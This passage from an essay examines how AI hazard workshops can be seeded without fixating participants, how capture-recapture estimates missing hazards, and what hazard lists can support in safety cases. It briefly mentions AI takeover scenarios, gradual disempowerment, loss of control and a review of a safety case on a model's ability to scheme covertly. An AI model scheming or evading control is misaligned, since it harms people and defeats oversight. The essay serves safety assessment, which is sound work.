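Each explanation predicts something different when an organiser changes one part of the exercise.

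| Explanation | Change to make | Sign that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Give only half the groups, chosen at random, the briefing before they write their lists | Groups without the briefing name more kinds of threat |
| Shared evidence | Give newcomers test results and incident reports without any scenarios | They arrive at the familiar threats anyway |
| Choice of participants | Invite people from other fields and give nobody a briefing | Their lists differ from the specialists' lists |
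| Rehearsal | Ask the same participants for new threats instead of responses | They name threats that the original exercise never mentioned |

More than one explanation could be right, and the comparisons can show how much each contributes. Suppose 4% of the threats listed by briefed specialists fall outside the familiar categories, compared with 10% for unbriefed specialists and 30% for unbriefed outsiders. Withholding the briefing would then add 6 percentage points, and replacing the specialists with outsiders would add another 20, so an organiser would gain more from changing who attends than from changing the briefing.

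Unfamiliar threats should count only if they are plausible, since outsiders might list more of them just because they know less about what AI can do. Raters who don't know where each entry came from could judge plausibility, as the panel did in Gallop's comparison of pre-mortems and brainstorming. The raters would need to come from several fields, because AI specialists might reject an unfamiliar failure in a hospital for the same reason they hadn't thought of it.

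If the shared-evidence explanation is right, lists should change when experiments or accidents reveal something new, and a danger should drop down the list when repeated tests find little support for it. If fixation is the cause, the old entries should stay and people should describe new events as examples of them. About 69% of respondents to the 2021 survey said that since entering the field they had become less convinced by the "Superintelligence" scenario, which resembles one in Nick Bostrom's book of that name. This is one sign of change, although respondents may only have come to expect other disasters to happen first.

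### Do new threat models get in?

Some exercises go beyond the most familiar stories. Özcan and colleagues built their five scenarios with morphological analysis, which involves listing the important uncertainties and the possible states of each, then looking for combinations that make sense together. The scenarios include futures in which AI capabilities stop improving, which a group retelling *AI 2027* would have been unlikely to write.

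The method still requires judgement. Ten uncertainties with three possible states each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which planners have to reduce to about five that people can discuss. They may keep the ones that sound plausible, and combinations that resemble well-known stories will probably sound more plausible. Writing out the full set at least leaves a record of what they rejected.

Sentient Futures instead changed the scenario and the guests, adapting the format of a game about AI and global power to examine consequences for animals, which such games rarely consider. In Warsaw, its players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media over four rounds and three hours. The adaptation shows that the format doesn't confine players to one threat. But they again received a starting scenario, so the new subject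 came from the organisers rather than the players.

The clearest addition to the circulating threat models is gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose influence as they hand more and more decisions to AI, without any sudden takeover. The idea entered wider discussion in 2025. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list it as a consequence of the scenario in which AI spreads widely but remains mostly under its users' control. It doesn't require a hostile machine or a malicious person, so stories about rogue AI leave it out.

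Gradual disempowerment is only partly a new idea. One of the five scenarios in the 2021 survey already described people slowly losing control of the future as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure. The newer account puts more weight on economies and governments that stop depending on people. Researchers developed both ideas in writing, and the Ottawa participants probably came across gradual disempowerment in the background paper. If so, the paper widened the range of threats they discussed, since security officials might well have talked only about attackers if the organisers had sent them nothing.

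## How can an exercise use examples without being narrowed by them?

Organisers who show no examples take a risk too, as the Ottawa workshop suggests. The practical choices are when to show an example, in what form and to whom, and whether people should write down their own ideas first. Researchers have tested most of these choices separately, nearly always with people inventing things.

### The case for seeds

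A participant who hears only "list what could go wrong" may write "hacking", which is too vague to act on. An example shows how much detail the organiser wants. *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work* (Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer, 2012) reports that people drew fewer pictures after seeing examples, perhaps because the examples raised their idea of an acceptable drawing. An organiser can also set the standard in words by asking what goes wrong, how it happens and who gets hurt. This is probably safer than showing an example, given the effect of the sample sketch in the Cambridge bicycle experiment.

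Seed examples also help people who know little about a field, such as the Google employees in the Farsight interviews who didn't normally consider harms. The University of Michigan reported that even people with ideas of their own can get stuck on the first one.

A group working without examples can also forget well-known dangers, and the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment show that experience doesn't guarantee anyone will notice what is missing. Each person may assume that somebody else will mention the obvious dangers.

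### When to show examples

Kulkarni and colleagues asked 81 people online to draw creatures for an Earth-like alien planet in two seven-minute sessions. The examples were three creatures with four legs, antennae and a tail, which participants could study for 90 seconds. One group saw them before the first session, another before the second, and another before both. The fourth group saw none and spent the time thinking. Raters who didn't know which group had made a drawing recorded its features and scored its creativity from 1 to 7.

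| Average | No examples | Early | Late | Early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features shared with the examples, per drawing | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Uncommon features, per drawing | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.21 |
| Creativity score | 3.71 | 4.10 | 3.43 | 4.22 |
| Drawings per session | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.68 | 3.00 |

People who saw the examples copied more regardless of when they saw them, although the increase for the late group fell just short of significance (p = .07). Raters gave higher scores to people who saw the examples early or twice, but not to those who saw them late. The late group also went from 4.10 drawings in the first session to 3.13 in the second. The late column covers both sessions, so it includes drawings made before people saw the examples.

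Kulkarni and colleagues advise designers to look at examples early and often. That may suit someone who wants one good drawing, but the researchers didn't measure variety. The evidence that examples lead to more uncommon features is also weak, because neither increase would be significant in an ordinary two-sided test (t = 1.61 and 1.72).

They suggest that late examples failed to inspire because people had already developed their own ideas and could take only the most obvious features from someone else's. If workshop participants react the same way to a late list of standard threats, they will add those threats more or less as written. That would make the list a poor source of inspiration, but it would do little harm if the list is meant to catch omissions.

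Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*, tested whether people should see examples when they run out of ideas. Participants had 15 minutes to think of products made from an imaginary fabric that could display images. Some could request examples, three at a time, some received them when they had not typed for 30 seconds, and some received them at the start and every three minutes after that. The analysis covered 97 people.

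| | No examples | On request | When idle | Every three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per person | 10.9 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 8.8 |
| Novelty (0 is average) | –0.18 | 0.18 | –0.01 | 0.05 |

People who asked for examples had more novel ideas than people who saw none. Most of them (79%) said they asked when they ran out of ideas. The number of ideas differed significantly only between the group shown examples when idle and the group shown them every three minutes. Siangliulue and colleagues say in their summary that examples at fixed intervals were worse than no examples, but their test doesn't support this.

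The novelty result may slightly overstate the benefit of letting people request examples. The researchers left out 7 of the 26 people who could request them, because those 7 had done so once or not at all. If the other 19 were more motivated than average, some of their advantage came from that.

The timing of the examples can reconcile the two experiments. Kulkarni's late group received examples at a fixed moment whether or not they needed them, while the people in the other study could wait until they were stuck. *Informing Design Defixation Using Interventions for Psychiatric Disorders* (Pedret and Shu, 2019), a review of ways to reduce fixation, recommends giving designers a few varied examples, and a break, once they have started work and become stuck. The advice about breaks fits a meta-analysis, *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009), which found that putting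 a problem aside for a while helped people, and helped most in tasks that call for many different ideas.

In a workshop, a story told after 20 minutes of listing can't remove anything people have already written, though it can still narrow what they add next.

### Stories, headings and analogies

A facilitator can give the same hint in several forms. To get a group thinking about how automated systems affect one another, the facilitator could describe two trading programs that set off a market crash, put up the heading "links with other systems", or say that two systems might react to each other faster than anyone can step in.

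The toy model of memory suggests why a heading might narrow people less than a story. Suppose a person can think of ten hazards, each with a strength of 1, and three of them belong to one category. If a heading names that category, the strength of those three rises to 2, and the chance that the person's next thought is one of them rises from 30% to 6/13, or 46%. If the facilitator instead describes one of the three, its strength rises to 4 and the strength of the other two rises to 2. The person then has a 4/15 chance, or 27%, of thinking of one of the other two, and the same chance of thinking of the facilitator's example again.

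The heading also lowers the chance of thinking of something outside the category, from 70% to 54%. It therefore makes sense to have people write their own lists first, then add headings only for areas the lists don't cover.

Direct evidence for headings is weaker than one would expect from the model. In one experiment, people given category names did about as well as people given specific examples in the number, originality and variety of their ideas. Both groups had more original ideas than people given nothing, but neither covered more categories. The experiment does not seem to have based its prompts on the categories each person had missed, as a facilitator can.

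The case for abstract descriptions is also indirect. Siangliulue and colleagues found that, among ideas that followed a requested example, 75% borrowed a surface feature, such as where on the body the fabric went, and 46% borrowed an underlying mechanism. Someone who hears about the trading programs may likewise think of money before thinking of systems that react to each other. Removing the setting leaves only the mechanism to borrow, but participants then have to find a use for it themselves, which a tired group may not manage.

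Distant analogies, such as a shipping failure for a group discussing hospital software, are even harder for people to use. Pedret and Shu cite research in which similar examples helped most early on and dissimilar ones helped most later. In another online experiment, inspirations from distant subjects could slow people down. A facilitator would do best to save distant analogies for a group that has run out of ideas, and to choose several from different fields, since varied examples tend to produce more varied solutions.

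The layout of examples also matters. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Formulating or Fixating*, had 182 people search for good solutions with the help of examples. Those who saw the examples in a plain list fixated more and did worse than those who saw each one at its place within the range of possible solutions. A facilitator could apply this by pinning each standard threat beside the group's own related hazards instead of handing out a list. The study used a controlled search problem, so applying its result to hazards is a guess.

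### Writing alone or talking together

In 1958, Donald Taylor and two colleagues compared groups of four who brainstormed aloud for 12 minutes with sets of four people who worked alone. With duplicates removed, the people who had worked alone had nearly twice as many different ideas. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 experiments of this kind. People working separately did better in 18 of them, including all 17 with groups of three or more. The other four, all with pairs, were ties.

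People who worked separately scored higher on total quality in all six studies that measured it, as one would expect from their longer lists, but average quality and the number of good or original ideas showed no consistent pattern.

Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the cause. They suspected that some people in a group leave the work to others, and asked 48 schoolboys in Tübingen to suggest, alone or in groups of four, ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the researchers to assess them individually, others only as a group. Individual assessment raised output, but boys who talked in groups still produced much less than boys who worked alone. In their fourth experiment, the researchers controlled when people could speak and found that waiting for a turn accounted for most of the groups' lost output.

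Waiting for a turn does harm beyond limiting speaking time, since groups often run out of ideas well before the session ends. People may forget an idea while they wait, or drop it because it no longer seems relevant, and listening interrupts their own thinking. A review chapter, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), also names turn-taking as the main cause of productivity loss. Silent writing removes the waiting and keeps people from hearing ideas they could fixate on.

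When participants type ideas into a shared screen, they don't have to wait their turn, but they still see each other's ideas. Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Electronic Brainstorming*, concluded that small groups do no better typing together than working separately, while groups of nine or more do clearly better. *The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, a reply by other researchers, argued that the evidence didn't establish an advantage for large groups. A typical workshop of a dozen people is in the disputed range.

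A group can switch between solo and group work during a session. *Patterns in Electronic Brainstorming* reports that people working separately had more ideas than groups sharing a screen in the first part of the session but fewer in the last part. Utley's *Alternate Solo & Team* cites three experiments by Runa Korde and Paul Paulus in which alternating between solo and group sessions produced the most ideas.

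The evidence on the best single idea is less consistent. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) compared teams that worked together throughout with teams whose members first worked alone. According to the university's news release, reposted in beSpacific's *Wharton School*, working alone first led to more and better ideas. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, apparently about an earlier version of the research, reported that teams working together throughout produced better top ideas when both had the same amount of time. This disagreement matters less for a hazard workshop.

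Group discussion is still useful after the lists are written. The British Psychological Society describes a study by Nicholas Kohn and colleagues, with 108 students in groups of three, in which groups were better than individuals at combining ideas. Many serious failures are combinations of problems, such as a faulty alarm on a night when the one person who could read it is off sick.

### Who should be in the room

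The University of Cambridge's *Thinking inside the box* describes a study in which designers at innovation consultancies told Nathan Crilly that diverse teams, building and testing models, and a facilitator who knows the risk all help to prevent fixation. They blamed fixation partly on commitment to early ideas and on workplaces where people own their ideas and so defend them. These are the designers' impressions, not measurements. Bettin's team likewise credited its mix of specialists, but had no uniform team for comparison.

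Outsiders won't help if they keep quiet. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment in which some participants were told that everyone else in their group had brainstormed in such groups before. They gave fewer ideas than people who weren't told this, and felt more reluctant to share them. A nurse surrounded by AI researchers could react in the same way. Diehl and Stroebe doubted that fear of judgement explains most of the loss of ideas in groups, but writing ideas down anonymously is easy and should still reduce that fear.

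Experience can cause fixation or protect against it. The designers Crilly studied remembered past failures vividly, and this made some of them stick to a few solutions they knew would work. Designers who had worked on many kinds of project expected any problem to have several solutions. They also learned to recognise fixation by looking back at times when they or a colleague had been stuck, which the study found to be the most effective guard against it.

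A short lesson may substitute for some of that experience. Pedret and Shu cite a study in which engineering students who had just heard a lecture on fixation produced designs that were less flawed than those of students who hadn't. The design academics in Linsey's peanut experiment knew far more about the subject and still fixated. Pedret and Shu suggest that the lecture worked because it came immediately before the task.

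### A two-hour workshop, step by step

Suppose a regional health service plans to let AI agents order drugs, schedule staff and move patients between hospitals. It invites 12 people, including two AI specialists, a security officer, a pharmacist, a night nurse, an accountant and a patient. The organiser has two hours and a standard list of 24 AI threats, which participants don't see at first.

| Minutes | What happens | Basis |
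|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator explains the plan, gives a brief warning about fixation and asks for hazards in a set form: what goes wrong, how, and who gets hurt. Nobody hears an example. | Experiments partly support the warning. The set form is inferred. |
| 10–30 | Everyone writes hazards alone, in silence and without names. | Experiments on other tasks support writing alone. Leaving out names is inferred. |
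| 30–45 | The group takes a break while two helpers merge duplicates and sort the hazards into categories chosen beforehand. | Experiments support the break. The sorting is inferred. |
| 45–65 | Everyone reads the pooled list in silence, then the group discusses how hazards might combine. | Experiments support both solo work before group work and combining ideas in groups. |
| 65–85 | The facilitator gives headings for the empty or thin categories, with a different heading for each pair of people. They write in silence. | Evidence on headings is mixed. Aiming them at gaps is inferred. |
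| 85–105 | The facilitator pins each standard threat beside related hazards, and the group marks it as already covered, missing or irrelevant. | Inferred from experiments on timing and layout. |
| 105–120 | Everyone writes any last hazards alone, and the helpers check the record. | Inferred. |

Giving participants different headings has some experimental support. Diehl and Stroebe describe a study in which people thought of more uses for an object if they believed that each group member had a different object, probably because they felt their own contribution mattered more. Different headings also keep one prompt from drawing the whole group into the same area.

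The helpers note the stage at which each hazard first appeared. The figures below are invented, as are the hazards.

| Stage | New hazards | New categories | One of the new hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent writing | 64 | 9 | An agent cancels an urgent drug order because it looks like a duplicate |
| After the pooled list | 11 | 1 | Two hospitals' agents keep transferring the same patient, each to free a bed |
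| After the headings | 18 | 3 | The software supplier raises its price once the staff who used to place orders have left |
| After the standard list | 5 | 1 | A criminal gains control of an agent and diverts opioids |

The group had already covered 17 of the 24 standard threats. It had to discuss only the other seven in any detail, and it added five of them and judged two irrelevant. The theft of opioids is the kind of obvious danger that several people may have left to the security officer, who perhaps saw no need to write it down.

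The record can't show which seed works best, because the group saw the headings before the standard list. The headings therefore got the credit for hazards that either might have prompted, as the pre-mortems did at Savannah River. If the organiser had started with the standard list, it might have been credited with 22 hazards, and the night nurse might not have thought of the cancelled order. The record does show what people had written before they saw each seed, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

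Two of the 12 participants work on AI and probably know the standard list well, so the 17 threats that participants covered unaided are not 17 independent confirmations. The helpers could ask everyone to mark hazards they remember reading about.

Researchers have tested parts of this sequence but not the whole. The pooled list is the most likely weak point, because 12 people read 64 hazards just before they look for new ones, and Kohn and Smith found that seeing many of other people's ideas reduced variety. An organiser who worries about this could hand out the headings before the pooled list, but would then have to choose them without knowing where the gaps are.

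The timing should also depend on the participants. If most of the group have never worked with AI and stop writing after five minutes, the facilitator can move to the headings early, then tell one unusual story, and save the standard list for the end as before. Specialists may need longer than 20 minutes alone, because their first few entries are likely to be the threats that every AI workshop discusses.

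## What can a hazard list from such an exercise support in a safety case?

The health service's workshop ended with 98 hazards. Suppose a neighbouring service runs its own workshop and lists much the same ones. That overlap alone would not justify claiming in a safety case that little is missing, because two groups that have read the same material can produce similar lists even if many hazards remain unfound.

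In aviation or nuclear power, engineers work from a detailed specification, and a safety case rests partly on their having analysed all the hazards (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026). AI developers discover many of a system's capabilities only after training it, so they can't list in advance everything it might do wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that developers of the most advanced models mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting in their safety frameworks, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards.

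### When new sessions add nothing

Researchers who interview people often stop at saturation, which *Qualitative data analysis* defines as the point at which more data no longer add new information or themes. An organiser could likewise hold workshops until one adds no new hazards to the list.

Even interviewers disagree about the rule. According to *Saturation in qualitative research*, researchers define saturation in different ways or not at all, although many treat it as a requirement for good work. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* traces the term to Glaser and Strauss, who used it in 1967 for the point where new data no longer help a researcher develop a category. By that definition, a group can saturate the category of cyberattacks without learning whether other categories exist.

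Giving every workshop the same examples can make a search look saturated too early. Suppose there are 40 hazards to find, and every workshop receives a sheet listing 15 of them and copies them all. Another 10 are fairly obvious, and each has a 50% chance of coming up in any session. The last 15 are unlike anything on the sheet, and each has a 2% chance. The table shows the averages.

| Session | New hazards | Still unfound |
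|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 13.9 |

The fifth session is slightly more likely than not to add no new hazards, and an organiser who stops there will have missed about 14. If the groups had worked without the sheet and each of the last 15 hazards had a 15% chance of coming up in each session, the fifth would still add more than one of them on average.

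Something similar may have happened in Fröhling and colleagues' repeated runs, where new risks became rarer although specialists could still add 19 more. A session that adds nothing is better evidence that the list is complete if its participants come from another field and have seen a different sheet, or none.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without counting them all. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised this method, known as capture-recapture, in 1896 for fish entering the Limfjord, and Lincoln devised it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. It can be used for any search by two or more people, with the formula

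total = first count × second count ÷ overlap.

Suppose Workshop A lists 30 hazards, Workshop B lists 24, and 20 appear on both lists. A found 20 of B's 24 hazards, or five-sixths, so A probably found about five-sixths of all the hazards. The estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 20 = 36. The two workshops found 34 between them, so only 2 seem to be missing.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 shared hazards were on a sheet that both workshops received. Those 15 are no evidence of how well either group searches, so the organiser should set them aside and apply the formula to the rest. Off the sheet, A has 15 hazards, B has 9 and they share 5, which gives an estimate of 15 × 9 ÷ 5 = 27. Adding back the 15 on the sheet brings the estimated total to 42, with 8 missing.

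The organiser can make this correction only for recorded seeds, but participants may also have read the same accident report months earlier or followed the same news. Suppose 3 of the 5 remaining shared hazards came from a report that people in both workshops had read. Without them, A has 12 hazards, B has 6 and they share 2, so the formula gives 36. Adding back the 18 hazards from the sheet and the report brings the total to 54.

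| Hazards set aside | A | B | Shared | Estimated total | Found | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 24 | 20 | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| 15 from the sheet | 15 | 9 | 5 | 42 | 34 | 8 |
| 15 from the sheet, 3 from a report | 12 | 6 | 2 | 54 | 34 | 20 |

Organisers don't usually record what participants have read, so they are likely to stop at 42 or even 36. Obvious hazards also make the estimate too low, even without shared reading, because both groups will find them. But if A consists of pharmacists and B of software engineers, their different specialisms may lead them to find few of the same hazards, and the formula will then give too high a total.

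### How accurate are the estimates?

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of faults. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's first use in software inspections, where people read a document to find its faults, to 1992. Eick and colleagues had inspectors search design documents separately before they met, then used the overlap in the faults they found to estimate how many remained. They didn't know the true number, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors' impressions agreed with the estimates.

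*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several formulas for estimating the total number of faults in a document. Professionals at a NASA centre each searched requirements documents that contained between 15 and 29 known faults, and the researchers combined their results into teams of different sizes. With two inspectors, the median estimates from three of the formulas were 36%, 45% and 52% too low. With three inspectors, they were 28% to 34% too low. Briand and colleagues concluded that no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

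An organiser might try to scale an estimate up to allow for this. If the usual shortfall is 45%, an estimate of 42 becomes 42 ÷ 0.55, or about 76. Briand and colleagues tried this kind of correction and found that it didn't work for individual documents, because some corrected estimates were still much too low and others were much too high.

They recommended the jackknife formula for teams of four or more, because it allows for some faults being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the formula adds a fraction, (*k* − 1)/*k*, of the faults that only one of the *k* inspectors found to the total number found. In the workshop example, 14 hazards appear on only one list, so the estimate is 34 + 14/2 = 41. The organiser gets the same answer with or without the hazards on the sheet, since none of them is among the 14. But with two inspectors, this formula's estimate was 52% too low.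 Ahrefors and colleagues found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, but that the field had too little experience of using such estimates in practice.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied the basic formula to real hazard lists. Two contractors competing to supply vehicle-mounted equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence each had to identify the equipment's hazards. One independent auditor compared their lists halfway through this phase, and another, who had not seen the earlier results, compared them at the end. The halfway figures below exclude some optional features that the customer later dropped.

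| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Found by either | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

By the end, each contractor seemed to have found more than 85% of the hazards. Caseley and colleagues suggested that the process had matured, and mentioned other work in which teams found 85% to 86% early in a project. But both contractors used checklists and worked from the same requirement and safety standard. Caseley and colleagues counted the shared requirement and standard as reasons for confidence, but these could also have led both teams to overlook the same hazards. The estimated total number of hazards fell by about 20 between the two comparisons, which may reflect design changes, entries that the contractors merged, or a different auditor's judgement.

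The auditors' judgement matters because two people rarely describe a hazard identically. One contractor listed "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level", which the auditor treated as a match. One had a single entry for human error and the other had three, including inadequate training. In the workshop example, if the organiser rejects one of the five matches that weren't on the sheet, the estimated number of missing hazards rises from 8 to about 14.

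Other pairs of teams have agreed much less, or much more. In one hospital comparison, two groups each identified 50 possible failures in the use of two antibiotics, but only 17 were on both lists. The basic formula estimates a total of about 147 failures, compared with the 83 they found. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, says that when it had equivalent expert teams examine the same industrial unit, their findings overlapped by 80%, but each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found.

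### What the list can support

Some missing hazards may be trivial, so whether the list is good enough depends on how serious the missing hazards are as well as how many there are. If each missing hazard independently has a 10% chance of being serious, the chance that none is serious is 0.9², or 81%, when 2 are missing, 43% when 8 are missing, and 12% when 20 are missing.

A safety case usually needs much more confidence than that. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system would not help attackers break into computers. That part has seven components, and being 95% confident in its conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each one, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If such an argument also depends on the claim that no serious hazard is missing, and people can be only 81% confident in that claim, they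 can't be more than 81% confident in the conclusion.

Weaker claims about the list are easier to defend.

| Claim | Does the list support it? |
|---|---|
| These people considered these hazards, starting from these seeds | Yes, if the organisers kept a record as they went |
| The service can control each listed hazard | Only with separate evidence for each control |
| Groups like these would find few more hazards | Partly, if several groups worked separately without shared seeds |
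| No serious hazard is missing | No |

For the two workshops, the safety case could state that they listed 34 hazards, that 15 of these came from a sheet both had seen, and that the overlap suggests at least 8 more. It should also name the kinds of hazard that nobody looked for. Taylor argues in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types they have found and which they have not investigated.

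A category with few entries may be one that nobody in the room understood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that an area with few entries in its own list of unsolved problems is probably poorly explored, and that readers shouldn't assume it is well developed or unimportant.

### How assessors treat hazards nobody has identified

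Assessors call a doubt that could undermine a safety case a defeater. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals covertly. It recommends that reviewers accept a remaining defeater only if somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk. Nobody can do this for an individual hazard that is still unknown, but an assessor can ask how likely the search was to miss something and who has accepted that risk.

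The review also advises assessors to judge the remaining risk themselves before they read the developer's judgement, to reduce bias. An assessor who begins with the developer's hazard list is seeded by it, just like a workshop participant who begins with a sheet. Barrett and colleagues consider blind spots inevitable when developers assess their own systems, and recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws.

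How much an assessor can expect from a hazard list depends on the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contrasts a potentially scheming AI coding agent with a future superintelligent AI. People can list the coding agent's routes to harm more easily, and can plausibly block them. When uncertainty is very deep, the safety case may need a different main claim.

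A developer can also state what its list leaves out and why, so that readers can tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight, even if they disagree with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers models whose parameters anyone can download. It excludes loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than proprietary release does, and commits to adding it if such evidence appears.

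*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that, of the companies it assessed, only Meta had committed to scanning for novel risks after release, though some companies have since revised their frameworks. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework included dedicated work on finding new risk categories and called its existing ones "almost certainly not exhaustive". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats accounting for uncertain and poorly understood future risks as a key goal of risk identification.

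### Is a well-documented search enough?

One view is that a good record of the exercise has to be enough, because nobody can prove that a hazard list is complete and the health service still has to decide whether to use the AI agents. If assessors insisted on completeness, they would either block every project or encourage people to make claims they can't support. A good record lets a decision-maker see who took part, what they had read and which subjects they left out, then weigh the remaining doubt against the benefits. Established industries have standards to measure such a record against. Barrett and colleagues point out that the standards for car electronics and aircraft software set out how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough.

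A record can also give false comfort. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Two workshops can document every seed and every participant and still have considered the same narrow range of hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls for developers to identify and reduce hazards from the start of development until they retire the system. It compares this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development as well as tests before release.

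A documented search is a reasonable basis for a decision that the service can reverse. The service could try the agents on one ward, let staff override every order, and reopen the list after each near miss or software update. The search is a much weaker basis for releasing a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't take the model back if the first serious failure is one that nobody listed.
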